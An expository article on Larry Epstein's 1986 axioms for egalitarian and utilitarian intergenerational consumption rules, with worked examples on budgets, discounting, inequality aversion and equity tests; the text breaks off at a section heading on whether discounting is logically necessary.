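# Epstein's 1986 axioms for utilitarian and egalitarian consumption rules across generations

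## The problem of dividing consumption among endless generations

Each generation consumes part of what it inherits and leaves the rest to its successors. Economists and philosophers who study intergenerational equity ask how much each generation should consume when generations continue without end and saving today makes more consumption possible later. They also ask whether a few general principles are enough to answer that question.

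In *Intergenerational consumption rules* (1986), published in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, the economist Larry Epstein set out seven axioms, conditions that an acceptable way of dividing consumption among generations should satisfy, and worked out which ways satisfy them. The axioms led him to two rules. The egalitarian rule gives every generation the same amount, as large as the economy allows. The utilitarian rule lets one generation consume more than another, by a margin that depends on the resources needed to provide for each.

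### The model

Epstein's model has infinite time, one good that represents all consumption, and a single consumer alive at any moment, who represents a whole generation. A consumption stream lists what each generation gets, with c(0) for the present one, c(1) for the next, and so on forever. An allocation problem is a set of feasible streams from which exactly one must be chosen. A consumption rule is a function that makes this choice for every feasible set it covers.

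Assuming a single good is less restrictive than it looks. Asheim and Buchholz (2000), in *The Malleability of Undiscounted Utilitarianism as a Criterion of Intergenerational Justice*, use a similar model and take "consumption" to include everything that affects a generation's livelihood. Assuming a single consumer is more restrictive, because it excludes population growth and inequality between people who live at the same time. In *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the debate over discounting, the philosopher Hilary Greaves calls the neglect of inequality within a period "by any standards far from innocuous", though most of the economics she surveys also neglects it. These assumptions isolate the conflict between earlier and later people.

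### From a technology to a budget

Which consumption streams are feasible depends on what the economy can produce. Suppose society starts with x units of a resource, and whatever it doesn't consume grows at a constant rate r per period. The present generation consumes c(0) and leaves x − c(0), which grows to (1 + r)(x − c(0)). The next generation consumes c(1) out of that stock, and so on. A stream is feasible if no generation consumes more than the stock available to it.

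That is an infinite list of conditions, one per generation, but it collapses into a single one. Let p(t) = (1 + r)^(−t). This is the amount society must set aside today to provide one unit for generation t. In today's units, the stock that generation t finds is x minus the cost of everything its predecessors consumed:

x − p(0)c(0) − p(1)c(1) − … − p(t−1)c(t−1).

Generation t can have c(t) exactly when p(t)c(t) is no larger than this remainder. If that holds for every t, the running total of costs never exceeds x, and if the running total never exceeds x, it holds for every t. So a stream is feasible if and only if

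p(0)c(0) + p(1)c(1) + p(2)c(2) + … ≤ x.

The endless chain of bequests therefore works like a budget, with x as the money available and p(0), p(1), … as the prices. At a return of 2 percent per period, providing one unit for generation 10 requires setting aside about 0.82 units today, and providing one for generation 100 requires about 0.14. Asheim, Bossert and colleagues (2008), in *Infinite-horizon choice functions*, credit Epstein's 1986 work with the observation that the bequests take this budget form. Asheim and Buchholz prove it for returns that vary over time. If a unit invested in period t yields a(t) units in the next, then p(t+1) = p(t)/a(t), and the budget has the same form.

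Linearity matters because, when returns fall as capital accumulates, the cost of providing for a later generation depends on how much earlier generations have saved. Prices therefore differ across consumption streams, and no single price vector describes the whole feasible set.

### The two rules in a two-generation economy

The egalitarian rule picks the largest feasible constant stream. Under the budget above, giving every generation c costs c times the sum of all the prices, so the largest affordable amount is x divided by that sum, provided the sum is finite. The utilitarian rule allows trade-offs, so the relative consumption of any two generations can change when prices change. Such a rule usually applies a utility function u, which turns a generation's consumption into a number, and picks the stream with the largest total utility.

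A two-generation economy used by Asheim and Buchholz shows the difference. Its feasible pairs are those with c1 + c2/4 ≤ 2, so each unit that generation 1 saves becomes four units for generation 2. If both generations consume the same amount c, the constraint becomes 1.25c ≤ 2. The highest equal consumption is therefore 1.6, and the egalitarian choice is (1.6, 1.6).

With u(c) = ln c and equal weights on both generations, the utilitarian choice maximizes ln c1 + ln c2. At the maximum, moving a small amount of consumption between generations must leave total utility unchanged. Taking a small amount from generation 1 lowers its utility by 1/c1 per unit, and generation 2 receives four times that amount, which raises its utility by 4/c2 per unit taken. Setting these equal gives c2 = 4c1, and the budget then gives (1, 4). Compared with the egalitarian stream, generation 1 consumes 0.6 less and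 generation 2 consumes 2.4 more.

Changing the price while keeping the initial resource at 2 separates the rules more clearly:

| Cost today of one unit for generation 2 | Egalitarian stream | Utilitarian stream, u(c) = ln c |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | (1.6, 1.6) | (1, 4) |
| 1/2 | (1.33, 1.33) | (1, 2) |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

A better technology raises everyone's consumption equally under the egalitarian rule, while under the logarithmic rule the whole benefit goes to generation 2. When saving earns nothing, as in the last row, the two rules agree because there is no longer a gain in total consumption to offset the inequality.

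If we replace the logarithm with u(c) = √c, which flattens out more slowly as consumption rises, the same calculation at a price of 1/4 gives (0.4, 6.4), leaving generation 1 with far less than the logarithm does. Asheim and Buchholz interpret the curvature of u as aversion to inequality between generations. The faster an extra unit loses value as people get richer, the closer the utilitarian stream comes to the equal one.

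### Two kinds of discounting

None of these calculations gave generation 2 less weight for coming later, yet providing it with one unit of consumption required giving up only a quarter of a unit today. People commonly call both a lower weight and this exchange rate "discounting", which causes much confusion.

The consumption interest rate is the net return, in later consumption, on consumption given up now. In the two-generation economy it is 3, or 300 percent, because one unit becomes four. This rate is a fact about technology that constrains any planner, whatever their moral outlook. Pure time discounting is an ethical choice to give a generation's utility less weight only because that generation comes later.

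An observer cannot tell from the chosen stream alone whether a planner discounts utility. Asheim and Buchholz point out that (1, 4) is the best stream both for a planner who uses the logarithm and weights the generations equally, and for one who uses the square root and gives generation 2 half the weight, which is a utility discount rate of 100 percent per generation. Even without discounting utility, the logarithmic planner at (1, 4) values an extra unit for generation 2 at a quarter of an extra unit for generation 1, only because generation 2 already has four times as much.

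Economists usually write the connection as the Ramsey equation, which Greaves gives in her survey as a discount rate on consumption equal to δ + ηg. Here δ is the rate of pure time discounting, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra unit loses value as consumption rises. (η is 1 for the logarithm and 1/2 for the square root.) Greaves cites the Lebègue report, a French government report of 2005, which took δ to be zero, g to be 2 percent a year and η to be 2. That gives a discount rate of 4 percent on consumption even with no pure time discounting. If society's consumption plan is the best one available, the discount rate also equals the return on additional investment; otherwise the two can differ.

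### Why economists turned to axioms

Anyone who picks a utility function and a discount rate and maximises must still explain why others should accept those choices. One can argue about this with axioms, by asking which general conditions a formula satisfies and which formulas satisfy the conditions one finds compelling.

Most of the early work applied this method to orderings, which are complete and transitive rankings of all streams, feasible or not. A complete ranking compares every pair of streams. A ranking is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. Impatience is a preference for having good things sooner. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few innocent-looking postulates about such a ranking imply impatience, at least for broad classes of streams, even though he did not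 assume it.

A later version of the result, from 1972, is easier to follow. As Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, presents it, Koopmans asked that small changes in a stream should not upset its place in the ranking, that the first generation's consumption should sometimes matter, and that raising some generations' consumption should never make a stream worse. He also asked that trade-offs among some generations should not depend on what the others get, and that deleting a first period common to two streams should leave their ranking unchanged. Every ordering that meets these conditions ranks streams by a discounted sum,

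u(c(0)) + αu(c(1)) + α²u(c(2)) + …,

with α strictly between 0 and 1. Roughly, the independence condition turns the ranking into a sum, the deletion condition makes each weight the same multiple of the one before, and the sum stays finite for steady consumption only if the weights shrink.

Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, made the conflict with equal treatment explicit. His theorem, which Lauwers notes he attributed to Menahem Yaari, states that no ordering satisfies finite anonymity, strong Pareto and continuity together. Finite anonymity means that swapping the levels of finitely many generations leaves a stream's ranking unchanged. Strong Pareto means that a stream is better if it gives some generation more and none less. Continuity means that if A is better than B, every stream close enough to A is also better than B, where the distance between two streams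 is the largest difference in any one period.

A short construction shows why. Let z be the endless stream 1; 1/2, 1; 1/3, 2/3, 1; and so on, where the nth block rises from 1/n to 1 in steps of 1/n. Let A be the stream that gives the first generation 1 and then continues with z, and let B be the stream that gives the first generation 0 and then continues with z. By strong Pareto, A is better than B. For any n, let C be the stream formed from B by moving the 1 at the end of the nth block to the first generation, shifting the block's other values one place later, and putting the first generation's 0 at the start of the block. This rearranges consumption among only n + 1 generations, so by finite anonymity C is exactly as good as B. The nth block of C is 0, 1/n, 2/n, up to (n−1)/n, so C differs from A by at most 1/n in any period. Continuity therefore requires C to be better than B when n is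 large enough, which contradicts their being equally good.

With infinitely many generations, continuity is more than a technicality, though it looks like one next to the other two. Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo (2026), in *Future-blindness and the product topology*, quote the economist Svensson, who wrote in 1980 that such an assumption "also reflects a value judgement". They give the example of a stream with one unit of consumption at some date and nothing at any other. Under Diamond's distance, that stream stays equally far from the zero stream however late the unit arrives. If closeness instead means agreement date by date, the stream approaches the zero stream as the unit is moved later. Andrade and colleagues prove that every ranking continuous in this date-by-date sense eventually ignores remote generations, however large the improvement offered to them.

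Asheim and colleagues report that Epstein added to these negative results in 1986, when he proved that a set of standard axioms is incompatible with the modest requirement that for any constant consumption stream there should be a better one that starts with lower consumption. Algaba, Moreno-Ternero and colleagues (2026), in *Intergenerational geometric transfers of income*, describe the dilemma as a choice between development and equity, since development requires the first generations to consume less so that later ones can consume more.

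A consumption rule specifies much less than an ordering. In the two-generation economy, the egalitarian rule selects (1.6, 1.6) but does not determine whether (1, 4) is better or worse than (2, 0). It never has to compare streams it would not choose in any economy, and these include the streams in the construction above whenever saving earns a positive return. Each of those streams sometimes gives a generation more than its successor. Swapping the two amounts would free resources, because later consumption takes fewer resources to provide, so an efficient rule that treats generations alike would not choose such a stream.

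Asheim and colleagues show that, in a model with a positive return on saving, the equal-consumption rule wastes nothing, passes a test of equal treatment that allows even reshuffling infinitely many generations, and can vary continuously with the initial resource. An ordering that generates the same choices may still exist, but it cannot be continuous in Diamond's sense while also satisfying strong Pareto and finite anonymity.

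## Epstein's seven axioms and three theorems

Epstein's seven axioms are called efficiency, positivity, equity, symmetry, homogeneity, consistency and continuity. This account relies on the published review of *Intergenerational consumption rules*. The review lists the axioms by name and summarizes three theorems, without formal statements or proofs. The definitions below give each name its usual meaning in economics, and Epstein's own wording may differ.

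Epstein published another paper on nearly the same subject in 1986, so "Epstein (1986)" in later work can refer to either. The other paper, *Intergenerational preference orderings*, appeared in *Social Choice and Welfare* and is about rankings of streams. It is the one Asheim and colleagues cite for the budget form of the bequest problem and for an incompatibility result.

### What the axioms usually mean

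A rule is efficient if no feasible stream gives some generation more than the chosen stream does and no generation less. Under a linear budget, this means the chosen stream uses up the whole resource. With infinitely many generations, a rule can be inefficient because it saves too much. In an example from Asheim and colleagues, every generation passes on its entire stock, so the stock grows forever and nobody consumes anything.

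Positivity usually means that every generation gets more than zero. In the two-generation economy where one saved unit becomes four, a planner who maximizes total consumption gives generation 1 nothing and generation 2 eight units. Positivity excludes that planner, but not one who maximizes the sum of the logarithms of consumption.

Asheim and colleagues adapt two of the standard meanings of equity to consumption rules. Under the Suppes-Sen test, a rule must not choose a stream if society could produce another one that, after reshuffling consumption among generations, gives some generation more and none less. Under the Pigou-Dalton test, a rule must not choose a stream if society could move consumption one for one from a better-off generation to a worse-off one without reversing their positions. Asheim and colleagues prove that, when saving earns a positive return, an efficient rule passes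 either test exactly when consumption never falls from one generation to the next. Both (1.6, 1.6) and (1, 4) therefore pass. The stream (1, 4) passes the Pigou-Dalton test despite its inequality because taking a unit from generation 2 gives generation 1 only a quarter of a unit, so a one-for-one transfer isn't feasible.

Symmetry usually means that a rule treats two people alike when nothing relevant in the problem distinguishes them. Here that would mean equal consumption for two generations whose consumption has the same price. Suppose both prices are 1 and the resource is 2. A planner with logarithmic utility who gives generation 2 half the weight of generation 1 chooses (1.33, 0.67), which violates symmetry.

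Thomson (2006), in *A Characterization of a Family of Rules*, defines homogeneity for rules that divide a bankrupt firm's assets among its creditors as the requirement that multiplying all claims and the amount to divide by the same number multiplies every award by that number. The natural counterpart for generations is that doubling the initial resource doubles everyone's consumption. Economists also use the word for a weaker condition, that doubling the resource and all prices together changes nothing. A consumption rule meets this condition automatically because the feasible set stays the same.

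The stronger condition restricts which utility functions a utilitarian planner can use. Take u(c) = −e^(−c) in the economy where one unit becomes four. The best stream always gives generation 2 about 1.39 units more than generation 1, however rich the society is. Doubling the resource from 2 to 4 changes the best stream from (1.32, 2.71) to (2.92, 4.31), which is far from double. For consumption to grow in proportion to the resource, the ratio of the two generations' marginal utilities must depend only on the ratio of their consumption. Among smooth utility functions that flatten out as consumption rises, only the logarithm and power functions such as √c have this property.

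At least two meanings of consistency would fit here. For Asheim and colleagues, a rule is time consistent if a later generation that applies it to the stock it inherits would continue the original plan. A rule that gives half of the resource to the first generation and divides the rest evenly among its successors fails, because the second generation, applying the same rule, would take half of what remained. In Thomson's version, if some claimants leave with their awards and the rule divides what is left among the others, those who stay should each get the same as before. Time consistency resembles the special case in which the earliest generations leave.

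A continuous rule responds to small changes in the problem with small changes in the chosen stream. This is weaker than requiring continuity of a whole ranking, the condition that led to the impossibility in Diamond's theorem. Asheim and colleagues construct a rule that is efficient, time consistent and equitable in both of their senses but not continuous. In their example, saved resources double each period. A generation leaves its successor one and a half times the stock it inherits if that stock is at most 1, and four thirds of it if the stock is larger. With an initial stock of exactly 1, the first two generations consume 0.25 and 0.5. Raising the stock to 1.0625 changes this to about 0.35 and 0.47, so the second generation loses from an increase in wealth.

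### From mixtures to pure rules

Theorem 1 imposes every axiom except continuity. The reviewer writes that the resulting rule "consists of various utilitarian and egalitarian components" but does not explain how they fit together.

Axioms often permit composite rules of this kind. Thomson gives a new proof of a theorem by the economist Hervé Moulin in which homogeneity, consistency and two further conditions lead to a family of bankruptcy rules. Each rule sorts creditors into priority classes and pays one class in full before the next gets anything. Within a class, it may divide money in proportion to claims, or equalize awards or losses, possibly with weights. The method may differ from class to class.

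An invented rule for two generations shows how a mixture of Epstein's two rules could satisfy everything but continuity. The planner maximizes the sum of the logarithms of consumption when one generation's price is less than half the other's, and equalizes consumption otherwise. With a resource of 2, a price of 1 for generation 1 and a price just below 1/2 for generation 2, the stream is close to (1, 2). When generation 2's price is exactly 1/2, the stream becomes (1.33, 1.33). The rule is efficient, gives both generations something, depends only on relative prices and treats the generations alike, but a negligible change in technology cuts generation 2's consumption by a third.

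Theorem 2 adds continuity, which rules out the mixtures. According to the reviewer, only the egalitarian rule and the utilitarian rule remain, and they "exist on different price domains".

Price domains matter because a rule can fail when there are infinitely many generations. If saving earns nothing, a unit of consumption for any generation costs one unit today, so the resource can't provide the same positive amount to every generation. The largest constant stream is then zero, which wastes the entire resource. The egalitarian rule therefore needs prices with a finite sum, while the utilitarian rule needs prices at which a best stream exists. Whether one exists also depends on the utility function.

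### The weak axiom and the third theorem

Theorem 3 characterizes the egalitarian rule alone, in what the reviewer calls a "somewhat broader environment". For this result, Epstein introduced a weakened version of the weak axiom of revealed preference, a condition from consumer choice theory. The ordinary axiom requires that if a rule picks stream A when B is feasible, it never picks B when A is feasible.

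The streams (1.6, 1.6) and (1, 2.2) both satisfy the budgets c1 + c2/4 ≤ 2 and c1 + c2 ≤ 3.2. A planner who chose (1.6, 1.6) from the first budget and (1, 2.2) from the second would violate the axiom by reversing a choice between the same two streams. The egalitarian rule picks (1.6, 1.6) both times. The logarithmic rule picks (1, 4) from the first budget and (1.6, 1.6) from the second. This does not violate the axiom, because (1, 4) totals 5 and so exceeds the second budget.

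Neither rule can violate the ordinary axiom, because each compares streams the same way regardless of what else is feasible. The egalitarian rule always selects the larger of two feasible constant streams, and the utilitarian rule, when it has a unique best stream, always selects the one with the higher total utility.

The reviewer doesn't specify the broader environment or the weakened axiom. If the environment includes economies with diminishing returns, the ordinary weak axiom suggests how a result about budgets could extend to them. Suppose two generations start with 4 units, and saving k of them produces 3√k for generation 2. Saving 1 unit gives each generation 3, the highest equal consumption. At that point, a little extra saving yields one and a half times as much later, so giving generation 2 more requires giving up consumption today at a rate of two thirds of a unit per unit. The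 budget with this rate that just allows (3, 3) is c1 + (2/3)c2 ≤ 5. It contains every stream this economy can produce, so a rule that picks (3, 3) from the budget must, by the weak axiom, also pick it from the economy's smaller, curved set.

The same argument would work for the utilitarian rule in this small economy, so it doesn't explain why Theorem 3 leaves that rule out. The reason may be the infinite horizon or how Epstein weakened the axiom.

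### Which axiom separates the two rules

According to the reviewer, Theorem 2 characterizes both the utilitarian and egalitarian rules with the same seven axioms, so none of the axioms is satisfied by one rule and violated by the other. Continuity excludes mixtures of the two, and which pure rule exists depends on the price domain.

The review supports this reading fairly well, since it mentions continuity as the only addition between the first two theorems and ties the difference between the pure rules to prices. It doesn't settle whether the two price domains overlap, or whether Epstein stated every axiom in the same form on both. With only two generations, prices can't decide between the rules, because the egalitarian and logarithmic rules both give an answer at every positive price and satisfy all seven axioms in their usual meanings. If the price domains do decide between the rules,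 it is because there are infinitely many generations.

Other characterizations in this literature do use an axiom to separate an egalitarian rule from a utilitarian one. In *Rawlsian equity and generalised utilitarianism with an infinite population*, Lauwers (1996) derives two rules for evaluating infinite utility streams. The first, based on anonymity, judges a stream by the lowest level that utility reaches or comes arbitrarily close to. The second, based on strong Pareto, is the discounted sum of utilities. He also finds that the first rule can work with comparisons of who is better off than whom, and the second with comparisons of gains and losses.

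Suga and Udagawa (2007), in *Axiomatic Re-examination of the Maximin Principle in Arrow-Dasgupta Economy*, study the maximin principle, which makes the worst-off generation as well off as possible, in an economy with a constant positive return on saving. They reach equal consumption, and their decisive axiom is one that utilitarians reject, Hammond equity (named after the economist Peter Hammond). It applies if two streams differ for only two generations and the same one of them is worse off in both. The stream that gives the worse-off generation more must then be at least as good, however much the other generation loses. For example, (1.01, 1.02) must be at least as good as (1, 4), although generation 1 gains only 0.01 units and generation 2 loses 2.98.

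Suga and Udagawa show that when generations care only about their own consumption, Hammond equity and two mild conditions together lead to a constant stream. The conditions are that a best stream exists under every budget and that a stream that makes every generation better off ranks higher. They also give a version for choice rules, in which a rule that selects a stream must also select any feasible stream that Hammond equity favors over it. Without this requirement, a rule that makes the first generation as well off as possible satisfies all their other conditions.

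A consumption rule selects only one stream, so under the choice version of Hammond equity it can never select an unequal one. Taking a little from a better-off generation always makes it feasible to give more to a worse-off one, and Hammond equity favors the resulting stream. For example, taking one unit from generation 2 in (1, 4) makes (1.25, 3) feasible. Epstein's equity axiom must be weaker, because the utilitarian rule satisfies it and still chooses unequal streams.

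Hammond equity no longer suffices when parents care about their children, because raising one generation's consumption also benefits the generation before it. A change therefore rarely affects just two generations. The philosopher John Rawls held that each generation cares about its immediate descendants, since otherwise maximin seemed to imply that nobody should save. The economist Kenneth Arrow later built this concern into a model, which Suga and Udagawa use. They replace Hammond equity with a condition on groups of successive generations, which compares the worst-off members of two groups first, then the next worst-off if those are equal.

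The resulting stream is saw-toothed. Suppose saved resources double each period, the initial stock is 2, and each generation's welfare is ln c(t) + 0.8 ln c(t+1). A constant stream would give everyone 1 unit and a welfare of 0. The maximin stream alternates between 0.83 and 1.33. Welfare is about 0.05 for generations with low consumption and 0.14 for the others. Even the worst-off are better off than under the constant stream, because they value what their children receive and saving is productive.

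This stream isn't time consistent. Suga and Udagawa (2008), in *Characterization of the Maximin Choice Function in a Simple Dynamic Economy*, credit the economist Partha Dasgupta with pointing out this defect. In the example, the second generation inherits 2.33 units and should consume 1.33. If it applied maximin again to that stock, it would treat itself as the first generation of a new saw-tooth and consume only 0.97.

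## What the two rules prescribe in three economies

Whether each rule gives an answer for infinitely many generations depends on how the resources needed to provide for a generation change the further in the future it lives. Three simple economies, none of them from Epstein's paper, illustrate this.

Each economy starts with x = 100 units of the resource. The utilitarian planner gives every generation equal weight and uses u(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η), or ln c when η = 1. Here η is the planner's inequality aversion, as in the Ramsey equation. These utility functions satisfy homogeneity, so doubling x would double every amount in the examples.

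### Two formulas and when they work

The egalitarian rule, as before, gives every generation x divided by the sum of all the prices, which must be finite.

For the utilitarian rule, consider what one more unit of today's resource achieves if society spends it on generation t. It buys 1/p(t) units of consumption, each worth c(t)^(−η) in utility. As with two generations, this gain must be the same for everyone at the best stream. Consumption must therefore be proportional to p(t)^(−1/η), and the cost of providing for generation t is proportional to p(t)^(1−1/η). Setting the total cost equal to x gives

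c(t) = x · p(t)^(−1/η) / [p(0)^(1−1/η) + p(1)^(1−1/η) + p(2)^(1−1/η) + …].

The sum in this formula must be finite too. Otherwise, any positive stream with the right proportions costs more than society has.

Total utility over endless generations is often infinite, so "the largest total" needs a definition. Asheim and Buchholz use the "catching up" criterion, which compares running totals. One stream is at least as good as another if any shortfall in its running total relative to the other's eventually vanishes.

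By this standard, the utilitarian formula gives the best stream whenever its sum is finite. Because marginal utility falls as consumption rises, replacing c(t) with another amount raises utility by at most the marginal utility at c(t) times the difference. Marginal utility at c(t) is proportional to p(t), so another stream's lead in total utility at any date is at most proportional to the extra resources it has used by then. Those extra resources can't exceed what the utilitarian stream leaves for later generations, which shrinks to zero when measured in today's units.

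### A constant return

Suppose saved resources double each generation, a return of about 2.3 percent a year if a generation lasts thirty years. Then p(t) = 2^(−t), the prices sum to 2, and the egalitarian rule gives each generation 50. Each consumes half of a stock of 100, and the other half grows back to 100.

With η = 2, the utilitarian stream is 29.3, 41.4, 58.6, 82.8 and so on, rising by 41 percent per generation. The first two generations get less than the 50 they would get under the egalitarian rule, and all later generations get more. Utility is −1/c, and the running total of utility is higher for the egalitarian stream through the fourth generation. After the fifth, the total is −0.096 for the utilitarian stream and −0.100 for the egalitarian one, and the gap keeps widening.

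With η = 10, the first generation gets 46.4 and consumption rises by 7 percent per generation. As η increases further, the amount for any given generation approaches 50. But consumption keeps growing, doubling every 10 generations when η is 10 and every 100 generations when η is 100, so generations far enough in the future are still much richer than the first.

In *Sustainable growth*, Asheim (2016) starts with a growth rate that seems ethically right and finds the η that produces it. If one saved unit becomes A units, consumption grows by a factor of A^(1/η) per generation. Someone who thinks consumption should rise by 10 percent per generation in this economy would therefore need an η of about 7.3.

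With η = 1 there is no best stream. The logarithm of c(t) equals the logarithm of the resource spent on generation t minus the logarithm of p(t), so the price only adds a constant to utility. The planner therefore only has to divide 100 units of today's resource among the generations, and total utility is highest when the shares are equal. Each share is 10 units with 10 generations and 1 unit with 100, but infinitely many generations can't all have the same positive share of a finite resource. This argument doesn't depend on the prices, so the undiscounted logarithmic rule, which worked well with two generations, fails in every economy with a linear budget and an infinite horizon.

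The planner always gains by postponing consumption. For example, a consumption stream can start at 50(2 − a) and grow by a factor of a each generation. With a = 1.9, the first generation gets 5 units. With a = 1.99, it gets only 0.5, but the running total of log utility overtakes that of the first stream after about a hundred generations. Raising a closer to 2 eventually gives a higher total again. In the limit, at a = 2, every generation saves everything and consumes nothing.

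Koopmans (1965), in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, found a similar problem in a model where the population grows forever and each generation's utility is weighted by its size. He named it "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, explains that saving makes a later burst of consumption possible and waiting longer lets more people share in it, so the planner never has a reason to stop waiting.

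Koopmans suggested that an open-ended future "imposes mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought". He traced the difficulty to endless population growth, because the economist Frank Ramsey had found a solution for a constant population. But the same difficulty arises in the doubling economy, where the population is constant, because a return that never diminishes is enough to cause it. Shiell's remedy is to exclude streams in which consumption ever falls, which removes the incentive to save for a splurge. It wouldn't help here, because consumption rises with every generation in the streams with a = 1.9 and a = 1.99.

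### Returns that fade

Now let p(t) = 1/(t + 1)². The return on saving is 300 percent for the first generation, 125 percent for the second and 78 percent for the third. It falls to about 2 percent by the hundredth generation and continues towards zero. The prices sum to about 1.645, so the egalitarian rule gives everyone 60.8. That is more than in the doubling economy, because the high early returns mean that less has to be saved for the next few generations.

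The utilitarian rule now fails at η = 2. Generation t should get t + 1 times as much as the first generation, which would make the cost of its consumption 1/(t + 1) times the first generation's. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so no positive starting level is affordable. But the sum grows very slowly. If the world ended after a thousand generations, the first would get 13.4, and if it ended after a million, the first would get 6.9. A planner who looked only a few dozen generations ahead would not notice the failure.

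The sum is finite only if η exceeds 2. At η = 4, consumption is proportional to the square root of t + 1, and the stream is 38.3, 54.1, 66.3, 76.6 and so on.

Lower returns require more inequality aversion because they make it harder to provide for the remote future. With fading returns, providing one unit to generation 99 takes a ten-thousandth of a unit today, whereas in the doubling economy it takes almost nothing. A planner who tolerates a lot of inequality wants to make remote generations very rich, and with fading returns that would take an infinite number of today's units in total.

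Asheim reports similar thresholds for standard growth models with diminishing returns. If capital k yields net output k^α, an undiscounted optimum exists only when η exceeds 1/α. To satisfy the condition for trading off consumption between neighboring dates, society must save a share 1/η of its output forever, and it accumulates too much capital if that share is α or more. With α = 0.3, η must be above 3.3. If production also needs an exhaustible resource with weight β, η must exceed (1 − β)/(α − β), which is 3.8 when β is 0.05. The Lebègue report's value of 2 would be too low in both cases.

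If returns fade a little faster, both rules fail. *Justifying Sustainability* (Asheim, Buchholz and Tungodden, 1999) gives the example of prices 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Saving always earns something at these prices, but their sum is infinite, so no positive constant stream is feasible. The utilitarian sum is also infinite at every η.

### A shrinking economy

Suppose instead that society loses half of its savings each generation, so p(t) = 2^t. Providing one unit for generation 10 requires saving 1,024 units today. No positive constant stream is feasible, so the egalitarian rule fails.

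The utilitarian rule can still prescribe a stream if inequality aversion is low. With η = 1/2, the generations get 50, 12.5, 3.1 and so on, each amount a quarter of the one before. Providing these amounts takes 50, 25, 12.5 and so on of today's resources, which adds up to 100.

With η = 2, the planner would let consumption fall by only 29 percent per generation. Since the cost per unit doubles each generation, spending would keep rising and its total would be infinite. An optimum exists only if the planner accepts a steeper decline in consumption.

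Whether the two rules can both have solutions in the same economy depends on η. When η is above 1, the utilitarian sum adds up prices raised to a power between 0 and 1. It can be finite only if prices fall towards zero. Raising a price below 1 to such a power makes it larger, so the sum of the prices themselves is then finite too, and the egalitarian rule has a solution wherever this utilitarian rule does. When η is below 1, the power is negative, and the utilitarian sum can be finite only if prices rise without limit. No positive constant stream is then affordable, so the two rules never have solutions in the same economy. Epstein's second theorem in *Intergenerational consumption rules*, which places the rules on different price domains, could fit either case.

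### Adding a discount factor

In the economy where saved resources double, again with η = 2, a planner might multiply the utility of generation t by 0.4^t. This is a utility discount rate of 150 percent per generation, or about 3.1 percent a year if a generation lasts thirty years. Consumption is then proportional to (0.4^t/p(t))^(1/2), which falls by about 11 percent per generation.

| Rule | Generation 0 | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
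|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Utilitarian, η = 2 | 29.3 | 41.4 | 58.6 | 82.8 | 937 |
| Utilitarian, η = 10 | 46.4 | 49.7 | 53.3 | 57.1 | 92.8 |
| Discounted, factor 0.4, η = 2 | 55.3 | 49.4 | 44.2 | 39.6 | 18.1 |

Consumption declines here because the planner's discounting outweighs the return on saving, even though the technology would have allowed everyone 50. Asheim shows that consumption falls whenever the return factor A is less than 1 divided by the discount factor. Here A is 2 and 1/0.4 is 2.5. With a discount factor of exactly 0.5, discounting and the return on saving cancel out, and everyone gets 50 whatever the value of η.

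Discounting solves the existence problem for logarithmic utility. A planner with η = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 consumes a tenth of the available stock in each generation, so consumption is 10, 18, 32.4 and so on.

When the return on saving falls towards zero, however, it eventually drops below any constant discount rate. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, consumption peaks around generation 198 and then declines towards zero, although every generation could have consumed 60.8.

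### Which streams treat generations equally

Asheim and colleagues prove in *Infinite-horizon choice functions* that, with a positive return, an efficient choice passes the Suppes-Sen test exactly when consumption never falls. This result distinguishes between these streams.

The discounted stream shows why a fall in consumption rules a stream out. It gives the first two generations 55.3 and 49.4. Suppose the first generation took 49.4 instead and saved the difference of 5.8. The second would receive an extra 11.7, for a total of 61.1. Swapping the two amounts gives the first generation 61.1 and the second 49.4, which is better for the first than the original stream and no worse for anyone else.

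The proof in the other direction uses the budget. If consumption never falls while prices decline, the largest amounts go to the generations that are cheapest to provide for, so no reshuffling can lower the total cost. An efficient stream uses the entire budget, so any other stream that could be reshuffled to improve on it would cost more than society has.

The egalitarian stream and both undiscounted utilitarian streams in the table pass, and the discounted one fails. But a discounted stream can also pass, as it does with a discount factor of 0.6 and η = 2, where consumption starts at 45.2 and rises by about 10 percent per generation.

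Rank-discounted utilitarianism, one of the criteria Asheim examines, orders generations from worst off to best off and gives less weight to the better off, so it discounts without favoring any date. In this economy, it selects the same rising stream as ordinary discounting when the discount factor is 0.6, but gives everyone 50 when the factor is 0.4.

*Justifying Sustainability* extends the test to the economy with fading returns. Asheim and colleagues require only that, when an earlier generation has more than the next, swapping their amounts is feasible and leaves something over. With a linear budget, this condition holds if prices always fall. In their example with prices 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, no stream passes the test, because no efficient stream exists that never declines.

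When saving earns no return, Asheim and colleagues find that every efficient stream passes the Suppes-Sen test, because reordering consumption across generations doesn't change the total resources used. The Pigou-Dalton test excludes every unequal stream, so the only one left gives every generation zero consumption, which is inefficient.

In the shrinking economy the cost argument is reversed, because later consumption is more expensive. An efficient stream therefore passes the Suppes-Sen test if consumption never rises. The utilitarian stream of 50, 12.5, 3.1 and so on passes, even though each generation gets only a quarter as much as the one before.

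## What the result means for discounting and for longtermist priorities

Economists have given two main reasons for discounting the utility of later generations, and Kenneth Arrow, a founder of social choice theory, held both. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, call them his strong and weak arguments. The strong argument is that weighting endless generations equally leads to a contradiction. The weak one is that equal weights would oblige the present generation to save far too much. Epstein's work on consumption rules helps to answer both. It helps longtermists, who hold that our effects on the far future matter most, much less, because their case depends largely on whether later generations will exist.

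### Is discounting logically necessary?

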